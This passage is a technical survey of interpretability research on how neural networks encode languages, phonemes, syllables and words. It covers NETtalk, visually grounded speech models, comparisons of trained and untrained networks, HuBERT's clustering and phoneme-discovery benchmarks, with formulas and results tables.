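A classifier trained to recognise about 200 languages had an average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.91 in the first layer, and the average never fell below 0.88. Vocabulary and script probably explain much of this performance. Thai, the only language in the set written in Thai script, scored close to 1.00, while Hindi, which shares its script with several others, scored about 0.76.

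Their most useful test keeps the words constant. *Este documento será publicado esta semana* ("This document will be published this week") is correct in both Portuguese and Spanish. The researchers collected 70 such strings, put an unambiguous sentence in one language before each, and measured only the vector of the ambiguous part. It moved towards the centroid of the preceding language, so the string's words alone can't explain its position. The movement could still come from traces of the preceding words rather than from a representation of Portuguese itself. The centroids are also less reliable for these strings than for parliamentary speeches. In the last layer, 97% of the strings in a Portuguese context were nearest to the French centroid.

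*CLaS-Bench* (2026) shows a different pattern of where language is visible in Llama-3.1-8B, a larger relative of the same model. The average vectors for different languages move steadily apart and are most distinct in the last third of the network. A classifier passes 99% accuracy only from layer 14 of 32 onwards. The two results are partly compatible, since a classifier can detect a small difference between languages long before that difference is the largest one in the vectors. They also come from models of different sizes and different sets of texts.

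Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Representations Interact*, looked for language families in three current models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Using the vectors for single words in each model's output vocabulary, they took the average difference between words and their translations as the direction from one language to another. Related languages overlapped more than unrelated ones, as in Kudugunta's network. They also report that the four Germanic languages form the corners of a tetrahedron, but almost any four points in a high-dimensional space do.

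Adding a language direction to the activations shifted the odds of the next word as expected for many language pairs, but had only a limited effect on the text the models then generated.

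## Phonemes in a network trained on images and spoken captions

Networks that read text receive input already divided into letters or words, but speech is a continuous signal, so a network that processes it has to find any units by itself. Linguists divide speech into phonemes, the sound categories that distinguish words in a language. In English, /b/ and /p/ are different phonemes because *bat* and *pat* are different words. Linguists also group phonemes into classes by how speakers produce them. Speakers produce plosives such as /b/ by blocking the air and then releasing it, and fricatives such as /s/ by forcing the air through a narrow gap.

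### Two networks trained with phoneme labels

Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987) clustered a network's hidden activations by sound in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, three years before Elman published his tree of words. Their network, NETtalk, converted spelling into pronunciation. It received seven letters at a time and had to output the phoneme for the middle one. The version they analysed had 80 hidden units and got 95% of the phonemes right on the 1,000 common English words it had trained on.

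They averaged the hidden activations for each of 79 pairs of a letter and a sound, such as *c* pronounced as /k/, and clustered the averages into a tree using complete linkage. The tree separated vowels from consonants completely. Within those two groups, vowels clustered mainly by letter and consonants more by sound. Three networks trained from different starting weights learned completely different weights but produced nearly the same tree.

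The split between vowels and consonants also fits NETtalk's behaviour. Early in training, it produced the same vowel for every vowel and the same consonant for every consonant, which sounded like babbling. After training, it rarely confused a vowel with a consonant.

But the training targets more or less contained the distinction between vowels and consonants. Most of NETtalk's 26 output units stood for articulatory features such as "voiced", "labial" or "high", and nearly every vowel had a height feature that almost no consonant had. The network couldn't produce the right features without separating the two groups. The grouping of vowels by letter may have needed no training at all, because every pronunciation of *a* activates the same input unit.

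Nagamine, Seltzer and Mesgarani (2015), in *Exploring how deep neural networks form phonemic categories*, studied a network that had learned to recognise phonemes from sound. From the first hidden layer on, single units responded selectively to particular manners and places of articulation (how and where the speaker obstructs the air). This selectivity became more explicit in deeper layers. Units selective for the same feature responded to different examples of it, so a group of them could cover the many ways one phoneme can sound.

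This network also learned from phoneme labels, which seem to matter a great deal. *Analyzing Distributional Learning of Phonemic Categories in Unsupervised Deep Neural Networks* compares networks trained on labelled and unlabelled speech, and finds that invariance to the different versions of a phoneme depended on the labels.

### Matching captions with photographs

In *Encoding of phonology in a recurrent neural model of grounded speech*, Alishahi, Barking and Chrupała (2017) looked for phonemes in an existing visually grounded speech model, which had learned to match spoken descriptions with photographs without any phoneme labels. The descriptions came from COCO, a large collection of captioned photographs, and a speech synthesiser read them aloud. The network received the descriptions only as audio.

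| Stage | Numbers per time step | What it computes |
|---|---|---|
| Acoustic input | 13 | A summary of a short slice of sound |
| Convolutional layer | 64 | A combination of six neighbouring slices, computed at every third slice |
| Recurrent layers 1 to 5 | 512 each | A combination of the layer below with the layer's own previous state |
| Attention layer | 512 for the whole caption | A weighted average of recurrent layer 5 over all time steps |

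The 13 input numbers are mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), which describe how the energy in a slice of sound is spread over low and high frequencies. The attention layer turns a caption of any length into one vector,

$$e = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t$$

where $h_t$ is the activation vector of the top recurrent layer at time $t$, and the weights $\alpha_t$ add up to 1. The network learns which moments deserve a large weight.

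A separate network, already trained to recognise objects, turned each photograph into 4,096 numbers, and a learned linear transformation placed these in the same space as the captions. Training moved each caption close to its own image and away from the others. It did so by minimising a total to which every wrong pairing of a caption with an image adds

$$\max(0,\ m + d_{\text{right}} - d_{\text{wrong}})$$

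Here $d_{\text{right}}$ is the cosine distance (one minus cosine similarity) between a caption and its own image, $d_{\text{wrong}}$ is the distance after replacing either the caption or the image with a wrong one, and $m$ is a fixed margin. If the margin is 0.2 and a caption is 0.3 from its own image, a wrong image at 0.6 adds nothing to the loss, because $0.2 + 0.3 - 0.6$ is below zero. A wrong image at 0.4 adds 0.1, so training will push it further away.

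This formula contains no term for phonemes. The network has to distinguish *bird* from *bear* because they go with different pictures, but it could in principle do so from the sound patterns of whole words, without using smaller units. Training still depended indirectly on labels, because the image network had learned from labelled objects. The synthesiser probably also made the task easier, since it generates speech from text and is likely to pronounce each phoneme more uniformly than people do.

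### From sound to a tree of phonemes

To cluster the activations by phoneme, Alishahi and colleagues needed to know when each phoneme occurred in the recordings. They used Gentle, a program that runs a speech recogniser on a recording and then finds the best match in time between the sound and its phonemic transcription. The network never received the resulting phoneme boundaries. Gentle failed on a small number of captions, which they left out.

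The researchers ran the captions through the network and recorded the activations of the convolutional and recurrent layers at every time step. For each occurrence of a phoneme, they averaged the activation vectors over its duration. To build the tree, they then averaged these vectors over all occurrences of the phoneme in captions held out from training, which left one vector per phoneme. They processed the MFCCs, which represent the raw sound, in the same way.

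They transcribed English with 40 phonemes: 16 vowels, 9 fricatives, 6 plosives, 4 approximants (such as /w/ and /l/), 3 nasals and 2 affricates (the first sounds of *chin* and *gin*). They clustered the 40 vectors with Euclidean distance and Ward's criterion. The design followed a study by Khalighinejad and colleagues, who recorded electrical brain responses in people listening to speech and found that these were organised by phonetic features.

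The branches of the tree from the first hidden layer substantially matched the six classes. The clearest exception was that /b/ and /g/ mixed with the rounded back vowels, such as the one in *boot*. Alishahi and colleagues point to shared movements of the lips and tongue. Speakers make /b/ with the lips and /g/ with the back of the tongue, and a rounded back vowel uses both. The network has no access to these movements, so it could detect any such resemblance only through the sound.

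To score the match, the researchers cut each tree into as many clusters as there are classes and computed the adjusted Rand index. They plotted the scores for the MFCCs and each layer but did not list the values. The score dropped notably from the MFCCs to the convolutional layer, then rose markedly at recurrent layer 1. They suspect the drop comes from averaging over each phoneme combined with the coarser timing of the convolutional layer, which keeps only a third of the time steps. Because the rise at recurrent layer 1 starts from this low point, it is weaker evidence than an equal rise above the MFCC score would be.

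The class sizes also make the index hard to interpret. Vowel pairs make up 120 of the 181 phoneme pairs that share a class. A tree that kept all the vowels in one cluster and sorted the 24 consonants at random into five groups of nearly equal size would score about 0.68 on average. A high score could therefore come almost entirely from the split between vowels and consonants, which NETtalk also showed. A tree that divided the vowels into front and back would score lower for making a distinction that linguists also use.

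### Decoding, discrimination and synonyms

Because any single analysis depends on choices such as the clustering algorithm, Alishahi and colleagues ran several others on the same network. In one, they trained a probing classifier to identify a phoneme from the activations for a single occurrence, using 5,000 captions, a third of them held out for testing. Always guessing the most common phoneme would be wrong 89% of the time. The classifier's error rates were between roughly 30% and 50%, according to a graph in the slides for their talk, *Encoding of Phonology in an RNN model of Grounded Speech*. Errors were high for the MFCCs and the convolutional layer and lowest for recurrent layers 1 and 2. They rose in the layers above, but even the top recurrent layer carried a good deal of information about phonemes.

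The discrimination test uses distances between vectors and needs no classifier, which makes it more like clustering. Each trial uses three syllables, such as *be*, *me* and *my*. *My* shares a consonant with *me* and no sounds with *be*. The answer counts as correct if the network's vector for *my* is closer to the one for *me* than to the one for *be*. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50. The researchers generated the syllables with the synthesiser and tested 34,288 triples.

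| Vectors | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| MFCCs | 0.72 |
| Convolutional layer | 0.73 |
| Recurrent layer 1 | 0.83 |
| Recurrent layer 2 | 0.84 |
| Recurrent layer 3 | 0.80 |
| Recurrent layer 4 | 0.77 |
| Recurrent layer 5 | 0.75 |
| After attention | 0.67 |

The comparison with the raw sound is clear here, unlike with the tree. The MFCCs are wrong on 28% of the triples and recurrent layer 2 on 16%. This improvement is useful because it is hard to recognise a phoneme in a different context from the acoustic features. In a 1967 experiment that Alishahi and colleagues describe, Liberman and colleagues found that people easily heard a difference between the /d/ of /di/ and the /d/ of /du/ when each sound played alone, but heard them as the same sound in the full syllables. The vectors in the lower recurrent layers likewise vary less with the neighbouring sound than the MFCCs do.

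The researchers also looked at the harder triples, in which the two competing phonemes belong to the same class. Accuracy on these was high for vowels but fell most steeply for them in the higher layers. For fricatives and approximants, accuracy started low and peaked around recurrent layer 2. The tree of classes cannot show how well the network separates phonemes within a class, since a network could group all the fricatives together without distinguishing them from one another.

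The last experiment tested whether the network's layers distinguish words that sound different but mean the same. The researchers chose 25 pairs of synonyms, such as *photo* and *picture*, and took captions containing either word. They synthesised two versions of each caption, one with each synonym, and trained a classifier to tell which word was present. The rest of the caption was identical, so the classifier couldn't rely on context. It made few errors on any recurrent layer and considerably more after the attention layer, though the graph shows error rates of roughly 30% or below even there, compared with 50% for guessing. After the attention layer, the classifier may partly be detecting a difference in meaning, if *photo* and *picture* go with slightly different images in the training data.

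### Why phonemes fade towards the top

The training task explains much of this pattern. The final vector only has to match an image, and *a girl looking at a photo* and *a girl looking at a picture* could describe the same image. Any difference between their vectors that comes only from the sound makes at least one of them a worse match. This constrains the lower layers less. They have to supply what the higher layers need to recognise words, and stable information about individual sounds is useful for that.

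The attention layer removes more phoneme information, partly because it averages over the whole caption. Averaging discards the order of the time steps, except for what the recurrent layers have encoded in each vector, and a single phoneme in a long caption contributes little to the average. The layer can also give most of the weight to moments that matter for the image. The score of 0.67 for isolated syllables probably slightly understates how much phoneme information this layer retains, because the network was trained on whole captions and most of the syllables describe nothing visible.

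Alishahi and colleagues were more surprised by how much phoneme information remained in the top recurrent layer. This may be partly because the network's recurrent layers have residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Information therefore passes to higher layers unless training removes it.

Nagamine and colleagues found the opposite trend in their speech recogniser, where phonetic features became more explicit with depth. This may be because the task determines which layers favour phonemes. Their network was trained to output phonemes, while this one was trained to match spoken captions to images.

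### Similar sounds cluster anyway

Acoustic similarity could explain the phoneme tree more simply than learning. Phonemes of the same class often sound alike. Fricatives are noisy and vowels have strong resonances, so their MFCC vectors differ even before the network processes them. An untrained network with random weights will usually map similar inputs to similar activation vectors, so it could produce the same grouping.

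In a speech network, the input already contains some of the grouping the researcher is looking for. Elman avoided this problem by giving his words equally distant input codes. The MFCCs serve as a baseline that needs no network, much like word counts in the text studies.

Alishahi and colleagues' own results give some support to this doubt. They measured the distance between every pair of phonemes in the MFCCs and in each layer, then correlated each layer's distances with those in the MFCCs. The correlations were significant for all layers and strongest for the lower ones, which include the layer used for the published tree. In these lower layers, phonemes that sounded alike tended to have similar activation vectors.

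Averaging could add to the effect, because the sounds before vowels differ on average from those before consonants. Plate had warned Elman about the same problem with words. The recurrent layers did better than the raw sound on the discrimination test, but the 2017 paper didn't include an untrained network for comparison, so the test doesn't show that the improvement came from training.

### Trained and untrained speech networks

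Chrupała, Higy and Alishahi (2020), two of whom worked on the earlier study, took up this question in *Analyzing analytical methods*. They noted that previous work on phonemes in neural networks, including their own, had not reported results for untrained networks. They compared trained and untrained versions of three models. The first was a visually grounded speech model related to the 2017 network but trained on captions spoken by people. The second had nearly the same design but learned to transcribe those captions. The third was a transformer trained to transcribe read speech.

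They used a probing classifier and representational similarity analysis, which checks whether items that are similar in one description are also similar in another. For example, it can compare recordings in pairs and correlate the similarity of their activation vectors with the similarity of their phonemes. Like clustering, representational similarity analysis works from similarities between vectors and, in its basic form, involves no training on the labels.

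They applied each method in a local and a global version. The local version uses the activations at a single time step and the phoneme audible at that moment. The global version pools the activations over a whole utterance, in the simplest case by averaging them. The global classifier then has to predict which phonemes occur somewhere in the utterance. The global similarity analysis compares whole strings of phonemes $a$ and $b$ using

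$$\text{sim}(a, b) = 1 - \frac{\text{Levenshtein}(a, b)}{\max(|a|, |b|)}$$

where the Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into the other. The strings for *cat* and *bat* differ by one substitution out of three phonemes, so their similarity is 0.67.

| Method | Recurrent models, trained and untrained | Transformer, trained and untrained |
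|---|---|---|
| Local classifier | Scores close together | Clearly apart |
| Local similarity | Low for both | Low for both |
| Global classifier and global similarity | Clearly apart from early recurrent layers on | Clearly apart |

From the local classifier alone, Chrupała and colleagues would have concluded that learning only weakly affects how recurrent models encode phonemes, because the untrained recurrent models did well, and better in higher layers. A random recurrent layer mixes the features of the current moment with each other and with those of earlier moments. A linear classifier can use both, since neighbouring sounds help to identify a phoneme. In the transformer, every time step combines information from all the others. With random weights, this produces nearly random activations, and adding layers does not help the classifier.

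The global results suggest a larger effect of learning, but part of the gap between trained and untrained scores comes from the method. Averaging a random recurrent network's activations over an utterance gives vectors close to zero, which carry little information, so the untrained model scores badly even though its individual time steps are informative. Chrupała and colleagues consider a clear separation between trained and untrained scores desirable in an analysis, but a method can also create that separation by discarding information that the untrained network preserves.

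They checked one other explanation for the global scores. Captions of similar images tend to contain the same words, so a network that encodes only the image content might seem to encode phoneme strings. To test this, they calculated how much the activations improve the prediction of phoneme similarity once image similarity is known:

$$R^2_{\text{partial}} = \frac{e_Z - e_{X+Z}}{e_Z}$$

Here $e_Z$ is the squared error when predicting from image similarity alone, and $e_{X+Z}$ is the error when activation similarity is added. Activations in the grounded model's top layers still contributed substantially to the prediction, so image content can't be the whole explanation. The network might, however, encode words. A model that recognises *dog* has implicitly encoded the word's three phonemes, and utterances that share words have similar phoneme strings even when their images look different.

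### What remains of the 2017 result

The comparison weakens Alishahi and colleagues' decoding result the most. Their classifier also worked on short stretches of sound, and its error fell sharply between the convolutional layer and the first recurrent layer. The 2020 results suggest that random recurrent layers could produce much of that fall. Random layers might also explain the better discrimination scores, but Chrupała and colleagues didn't test this.

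Training on images probably caused the decline in the higher layers. Local phoneme scores rose with depth in the untrained recurrent models of 2020, but fell after recurrent layer 2 in the trained 2017 network. The comparison is indirect because the two studies used different kinds of recurrent layer.

Grounded speech models may not all encode phonemes best in their lower layers. In the 2020 grounded model, most analyses found the strongest encoding in recurrent layers 3 and 4, the top two of its four. That model was trained on human speech and a smaller collection of captions, and its recurrent layers processed each caption in both directions. Any of these differences could change which layer encodes phonemes best.

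The 2020 study neither confirms nor refutes the tree, because it didn't cluster anything. Its nearest equivalent, the local similarity analysis, gave low scores for both trained and untrained models. Chrupała and colleagues think this may be a statistical effect of comparing graded similarities with a yes-or-no label, where "no" is far more common. A tree of averaged phonemes doesn't have that problem, so it may reveal more, but the extra averaging can produce classes even in an untrained network.

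One could measure how much of the tree was there before training by running the aligned captions through the 2017 architecture with several sets of random weights and clustering the 40 phonemes in the same way. A separate experiment would have to establish whether the network uses phoneme classes to match captions with images. For instance, one could shift the activations for a /b/ towards those for a /p/ and check whether *bear* then retrieves pictures of pears.

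## Words and phones found in unlabelled speech

Alishahi and colleagues built their tree of phonemes from speech in which an alignment program had already marked where each phoneme began and ended. Recordings of an undocumented language have no such marks, so several research groups have used clustering to discover the units of speech, and have looked at transcripts only afterwards to check the results.

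### Matching stretches of speech with parts of a photograph

In *Learning Word-Like Units from Joint Audio-Visual Analysis*, Harwath and Glass (2017) looked for whole words in 522 hours of people describing photographs aloud in their own words. They trained a network on 214,585 pairs, each a photograph and its spoken caption. One branch of the network turns the photograph into a vector of 1,024 numbers, and the other does the same for the caption. The dot product of the two vectors measures how well they match, and training makes this score higher for true pairs than for mismatched ones. Most of the image branch came from a network already trained on labelled photographs, but the speech had no transcripts.

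The speech branch averages over time at the end, so it accepts a recording of any length. The trained network can therefore compare half a second of speech with one corner of a photograph. Harwath and Glass used this to pick out promising stretches of each caption:

1. Lay a 10 by 10 grid over the photograph and take every crop that follows the grid lines, is not too elongated, and spans at least 30% of the width and height. This gives a few thousand crops.
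2. Take every stretch of the caption between 0.5 and 1 second long, with starting points 0.1 seconds apart.
3. Compute the match between every stretch and every crop, and rank the pairs.
4. Go down the ranking and keep the best pairs. Skip a stretch if at least 40% of it is silence or if it overlaps noticeably with one already kept. Stop after ten pairs, or when the match falls below half of the best one.

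This left 1,161,305 pairs, about five per caption. They then ran k-means on the speech vectors and, separately, on the image vectors. To link a speech cluster $A$ with an image cluster $I$, they added up the matches between their members,

$$\text{Affinity}(I, A) = \sum_{i \in I} \sum_{a \in A} i \cdot a \; \text{Pair}(i, a)$$

where Pair is 1 if the procedure had kept that crop and that stretch together, and 0 otherwise. A cluster of stretches containing *lighthouse* ends up linked to a cluster of crops that show lighthouses. Because the formula is a sum and not an average, it favours large clusters.

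To score the clusters, they transcribed the captions with a commercial speech recogniser and labelled each cluster with its most common word or phrase. Their purity measure is lenient, since a stretch of speech containing *the lighthouse* counts as correct in the *lighthouse* cluster. They also report coverage, the share of a word's occurrences in the captions that fall in its cluster. The table shows some clusters for $K = 500$.

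| Cluster label | Stretches | Purity | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| skyscraper | 843 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| kitchen | 3,200 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| castle | 1,298 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| baseball | 2,777 | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| tree (largest of three) | 5,303 | 0.90 | 0.16 |

The *castle* cluster also contained *capital*, *council* and *capitol*, which sound similar. Coverage for *tree* is low partly because its occurrences are spread over several clusters.

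These are among the 50 tightest clusters. The full set at $K = 500$ is much less pure, with a purity of 0.40. Harwath and Glass found that clusters whose members lie close to their mean tend to be purer, so they dropped the loosest ones. This raised purity to 0.59 but discarded 43% of the stretches. This filtering needs no transcripts, because it relies only on each cluster's spread. Increasing $K$ from 250 to 2000 raised purity only from 0.36 to 0.43.

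The clusters reflect meaning as well as sound. In a plot of the cluster means, *lake*, *river*, *pond* and *waterfall* lay close together, as one would expect from vectors trained to match pictures. The word categories are unlikely to be simple copies of the labels on the photographs used to train the image network. Of 197 distinct cluster labels, only 16 exactly matched one of the network's 1,000 object classes, and 134 had no close relative among them. However, an image network can distinguish scenes it has no name for, so it may still have contributed to the other categories. The method is limited to words that go with something visible.

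### Where one sound meets the next

Harwath and Glass (2019), in *Towards Visually Grounded Sub-Word Speech Unit Discovery*, looked for smaller units in the second layer of a similar network. They measured the overall strength of the layer's activations at each time step $n$,

$$e[n] = \sqrt{\sum_f A[n, f]^2}$$

where $A[n, f]$ is the activation of unit $f$. The strength rises and falls, and its peaks tend to coincide with the transitions between phones. On TIMIT, a collection of recordings with marked phone boundaries, 89% of the peaks were within 20 milliseconds of a boundary, and the peaks found 71% of the boundaries. This gives an F1 score of 0.79. Three earlier methods had scored between 0.73 and 0.78, but this network had trained on 400,000 captioned images, so the comparison isn't a fair one.

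Most peaks (76.5%) captured a boundary between two phones, so clustering the activations at the peaks grouped pairs of sounds more than single phonemes. The clusters agreed best with broad classes, such as a vowel followed by a plosive, when there were 40 of them, while agreement with the exact phones levelled off between 200 and 700 clusters.

The researchers also tested whether the network uses these moments. They set the layer's activations to zero everywhere except at the peaks, which removed 91.6% of the time steps, and readjusted only the constants in the next layer. The share of trials in which the network ranked the right image or caption among its top ten fell from 63% to 35%. Keeping the same number of random or evenly spaced time steps gave worse results, as did keeping the midpoints between peaks. The network therefore relies on the transitions more than on other moments, but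 the experiment doesn't show that it uses the groups k-means found among them.

### A codebook inside the network

One way to make a network use its clusters is to build them in. Harwath, Hsu and Glass (2019), in *Learning Hierarchical Discrete Linguistic Units from Visually-Grounded Speech*, inserted a codebook of 1,024 learned vectors after a layer. At each time step, the codebook replaces the layer's activation vector $x_t$ with the nearest entry $E_k$:

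$$k = \arg\min_j \lVert x_t - E_j \rVert$$

This is the assignment step of k-means. During training, each entry moves towards a running average of the vectors assigned to it. The layers above receive only $E_k$, so any information they get about the caption must come through the clusters.

The model has one codebook at a lower layer and another at a higher one. In the configuration that detected words best, 279 entries in the upper codebook each detected a particular word with an F1 score above 0.5. The entries for *pantry* and *kitchen* scored about 0.90. The paper's abstract describes the 279 entries as 279 words, but some entries detect the same word. For example, three of the best 14 respond to *background*.

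The 279 word detectors appeared only when the researchers trained the upper codebook before adding the lower one. When they trained the lower codebook first, the upper one had 5 word detectors and represented phones instead.

| Trained first | Word detectors in upper codebook | Phone discrimination error, upper codebook | Right item in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper codebook | 279 | 33.7% | 0.760 |
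| Lower codebook | 5 | 14.5% | 0.764 |

The discrimination test works like the one Alishahi and colleagues ran with syllables, but uses three-phone sequences that differ only in the middle phone. The two networks have the same architecture and match captions with images equally well, but words appear in one network at the layer where phones appear in the other. The layer in which a linguistic category appears can therefore depend on training history as well as on architecture and task.

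### Training a network to predict clusters

Hsu, Bolte and colleagues (2021), in *HuBERT*, used clusters as the training signal itself. HuBERT learns from audio alone, without images or text, in several rounds:

1. Describe each short frame of sound by 39 numbers: the 13 MFCCs and measures of how they change over time. Run k-means with $K = 100$, so that every frame has a cluster number.
2. Hide stretches of ten frames, or 0.2 seconds, and train a transformer to predict the cluster numbers of the hidden frames from the rest of the recording.
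3. Run k-means again with $K = 500$, this time on the activations of the transformer's sixth layer.
4. Train a new transformer from these cluster numbers in the same way.

Training minimises

$$L = -\sum_{t \in M} \log p(z_t \mid \tilde X, t)$$

where $M$ is the set of hidden frames, $z_t$ is the cluster number of frame $t$, and $\tilde X$ is the recording with the hidden parts masked.

The network can learn much from the first step's clusters even though they are poor. The hidden frames aren't part of its input, so it can predict only what can be inferred from the surrounding frames, such as which sound is likely to come next. It can't predict accidental variation in the cluster numbers, so that variation probably does limited harm. Hsu and colleagues argue that the labels need to be consistent more than they need to be correct.

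In one experiment that supports this, they trained networks to predict the 100 MFCC clusters and then fine-tuned them to transcribe speech, using ten hours of transcribed recordings. A network that had predicted clusters only for hidden frames got 18% of the words wrong. One that had predicted them only for visible frames got 96% wrong, because it had just learned to imitate the clustering.

### How well HuBERT's clusters match phones

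To score the clusters, Hsu and colleagues used a speech recogniser to give every frame a phone label $y$ alongside its cluster number $z$. Phone purity is ordinary purity counted over frames:

$$\text{phone purity} = \sum_j p(z = j)\, \max_i\, p(y = i \mid z = j)$$

It is the accuracy one would get by transcribing each cluster as its commonest phone. Cluster purity reverses the roles and measures how far the frames of one phone stay together in one cluster:

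$$\text{cluster purity} = \sum_i p(y = i)\, \max_j\, p(z = j \mid y = i)$$

Phone-normalised mutual information (PNMI) is the share of the uncertainty about the phone that disappears once the cluster is known:

$$\text{PNMI} = \frac{I(y; z)}{H(y)} = 1 - \frac{H(y \mid z)}{H(y)}$$

Unlike normalised mutual information, PNMI divides only by the entropy of the phones and so has no penalty for using many clusters.

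Hsu and colleagues list PNMI for a few layers in two comparisons, and the values differ somewhat between the two for the same vectors and $K$.

| Vectors clustered | First comparison, $K = 100$ | First comparison, $K = 500$ | Second comparison, $K = 500$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFCCs | 0.253 | 0.287 | 0.276 |
| First-round network, layer 6 | 0.575 | 0.686 | 0.637 |
| Second-round network, layer 9 | – | – | 0.704 |

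PNMI rose by far the most between the raw sound and the first-round network, from about 0.25 to 0.637. That network's activations therefore contain much more information about phones than the cluster numbers it was trained on. The second round raised PNMI to 0.704.

In the first-round network, the middle layers, around the sixth, gave the best clusters, and the last few layers gave much worse ones. Hsu and colleagues suggest that the last layers learned to reproduce the poor labels. In the second round, which used better labels, later layers generally gave better clusters. HuBERT's architecture is based on that of wav2vec 2.0, an earlier speech model. *Iterative refinement, not training objective, makes HuBERT behave differently from wav2vec 2.0* (2025) attributes the differences between the two models to HuBERT's repeated clustering.

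Training is the most likely source of the improvement over MFCCs, although Hsu and colleagues didn't cluster the activations of an untrained network for comparison. Chrupała and colleagues found that a classifier identified phonemes from single time steps much less accurately using activations from a speech transformer with random weights than using those from a trained one.

Clusters with a higher PNMI aren't always better training labels. Grouping MFCCs into 500 clusters gave a higher PNMI than grouping them into 100 (0.276 against 0.243), but the network trained on the 500 clusters made slightly more transcription errors (18.4% against 17.9%).

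### Why one phoneme gets many clusters

English has about 40 phonemes, so 500 clusters average more than ten per phoneme. The words *see*, *sue*, *she* and *shoe* show why the extra clusters raise purity. They combine two consonants with two vowels, and a speaker rounds the lips for the vowel of *sue* while pronouncing the *s*. Suppose we record 100 frames of the consonant from each word. Suppose also that changing the following vowel moves the activation vector by 2, and changing the consonant moves it by 1 in a perpendicular direction.

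With two clusters, k-means splits the frames by vowel, because the vowels differ more than the consonants and this split minimises the squared distances. Each cluster then contains both consonants in equal parts. With four clusters, each combination of vowel and consonant has its own cluster, so each cluster contains only one consonant.

| Clusters | Phone purity | Cluster purity | PNMI | Normalised mutual information |
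|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 400 (one per frame) | 1.00 | 0.005 | 1.00 | 0.21 |

Going from two to four clusters is an improvement, because the vectors contained the difference between the consonants and two clusters were too few to show it. Going from four to 400 adds nothing, but phone purity and PNMI stay at their maximum and only the other two scores fall. HuBERT's MFCC clusters show the same trade-off on a smaller scale. Increasing the number of clusters from 100 to 500 raised phone purity from 0.335 to 0.356 and lowered cluster purity from 0.099 to 0.031.

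Real speech vectors vary with the neighbouring sounds. *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces* (2026) argues that speech models encode surrounding phones in directions that depend on the phones' positions and are at right angles to each other, much like the consonant and the vowel in this example. Unlike a classifier, k-means can't ignore the directions that encode neighbouring phones, so it may split a phoneme by its neighbours before it separates two similar phonemes.

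Clusters can also correspond to parts of a phone. HuBERT assigns a cluster every 20 milliseconds, while a phone in TIMIT lasts 82 milliseconds on average, so its beginning, middle and end can fall in different clusters. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Self-supervised Discrete Representations of Speech* (2023) describes each phone by how often it occurs with each cluster and concludes that the clusters stand for events smaller than a phoneme. Vowels were spread over more clusters than consonants. Phones that sound alike had similar distributions, and when phones were grouped by these distributions, the first split was between obstruents (such as plosives and fricatives) and sonorants (such as vowels and nasals). The analysis didn't control for the speaker or the neighbouring sounds, so it doesn't show why vowels vary more.

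Individual HuBERT clusters seem to match phonemes much more closely than speakers. *Analysing Discrete Self Supervised Speech Representation for Spoken Language Modeling* (2023) measured how well HuBERT clusters agree with phonemes, speakers and gender using the V-measure, which is equivalent to normalised mutual information. With 100 clusters, the score was about 45 out of 100 for phonemes and below 2 for both speaker and gender. Doubling the number of clusters raised all three scores slightly. A longer sequence of clusters might still reveal the speaker despite the low score for single frames, since small differences in how often people use each cluster can add up.

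Plots are harder to interpret than such scores. *An Empirical Analysis of Discrete Unit Representations in Speech Language Modeling Pre-training* (2025) aligned 250 clusters from WavLM, another speech model, with English phonemes and plotted how often each pair occurs together. The plot has a clear diagonal, which the paper takes as evidence that clusters specialise in phonemes. But cluster numbers have no natural order, and sorting the clusters by their most common phoneme would produce a diagonal even if the associations were fairly weak.

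### One cluster per phoneme, in twelve languages

These results are mostly for English and use far more clusters than phonemes. *DiscoPhon* (Poli, Khentout and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder test in twelve languages, including Basque, Mandarin, Swahili, Tamil and Wolof. A system gets ten hours of untranscribed speech in a language new to it and has to divide the speech into units. In the easier version, it uses 256 units, and the evaluation assigns each unit to its most common phoneme. In the harder version, it gets one unit per phoneme plus one for silence, and no two units may stand for the same phoneme.

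The researchers trained HuBERT and SpidR, a newer speech model, on some languages and tested them on six others. With 256 units, the highest average PNMI across the six test languages was 0.65, but the resulting transcriptions were poor. The phone error rate counts wrong, missing and extra phones as a share of the true number, so it can exceed 100%. The best system's average was 62%, ranging from 41% in Basque to 96% in Mandarin. More than two thirds of its errors were extra phones, because the units often change in the middle of a sound. PNMI doesn't measure this directly because it treats every frame separately.

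With one unit per phoneme, the best average error on the test languages was 120%. Poli and colleagues attribute this more to the strict assignment than to the smaller number of units. Common sounds such as /a/ naturally take up several units, which leaves some rare phonemes with units that represent them badly. So speech models encode a good deal about phonemes in unfamiliar languages, but k-means doesn't divide the vectors into the phonemes a linguist would identify.

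Linguists don't always agree on how many phonemes a language has. DiscoPhon counts 27 in Turkish, while *MauBERT* (2025) uses an inventory of 47 because it includes every phone in its aligned transcripts. *MauBERT* predicted the inventories of five languages, with F1 scores from 0.63 for Turkish to 0.84 for Thai, using the cutoff that gave the best score for each language. Of the 22 Turkish phones it missed, 19 were long consonants. These would not count as misses under DiscoPhon's inventory, which doesn't list long consonants separately for Turkish.

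### Syllables and words

Clusters that change every few hundredths of a second produce very long sequences, which are hard to train a language model on, so researchers have looked for syllables. In *ZeroSyl*, Visser, Malan and colleagues (2026) found syllable boundaries in WavLM without training it further. They measured the length of the activation vector in layer 13 at each time step and marked a boundary at each prominent peak. Harwath and Glass had used nearly the same measurement to find transitions between phones. Visser, Malan and colleagues then averaged the layer 22 activations between boundaries and ran k-means on the averages with $K = 10{,}000$.

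The combined F1 score for finding whole syllables in English audiobooks was 54%, counting a syllable as found only if both ends were within 50 milliseconds of the true boundaries. The best system that needs extra training reached 56%. In the table comparing the clusters, inverse purity corresponds to HuBERT's cluster purity, and the last column is PNMI with syllables in place of phones.

| System | Clusters | Purity | Inverse purity | Syllable-normalised mutual information |
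|---|---|---|---|---|
| SyllableLM | 8,000 | 67.5% | 23.2% | 82.6% |
| Sylber | 10,000 | 73.5% | 28.4% | 83.5% |
| ZeroSyl | 9,116 | 79.9% | 32.0% | 88.9% |

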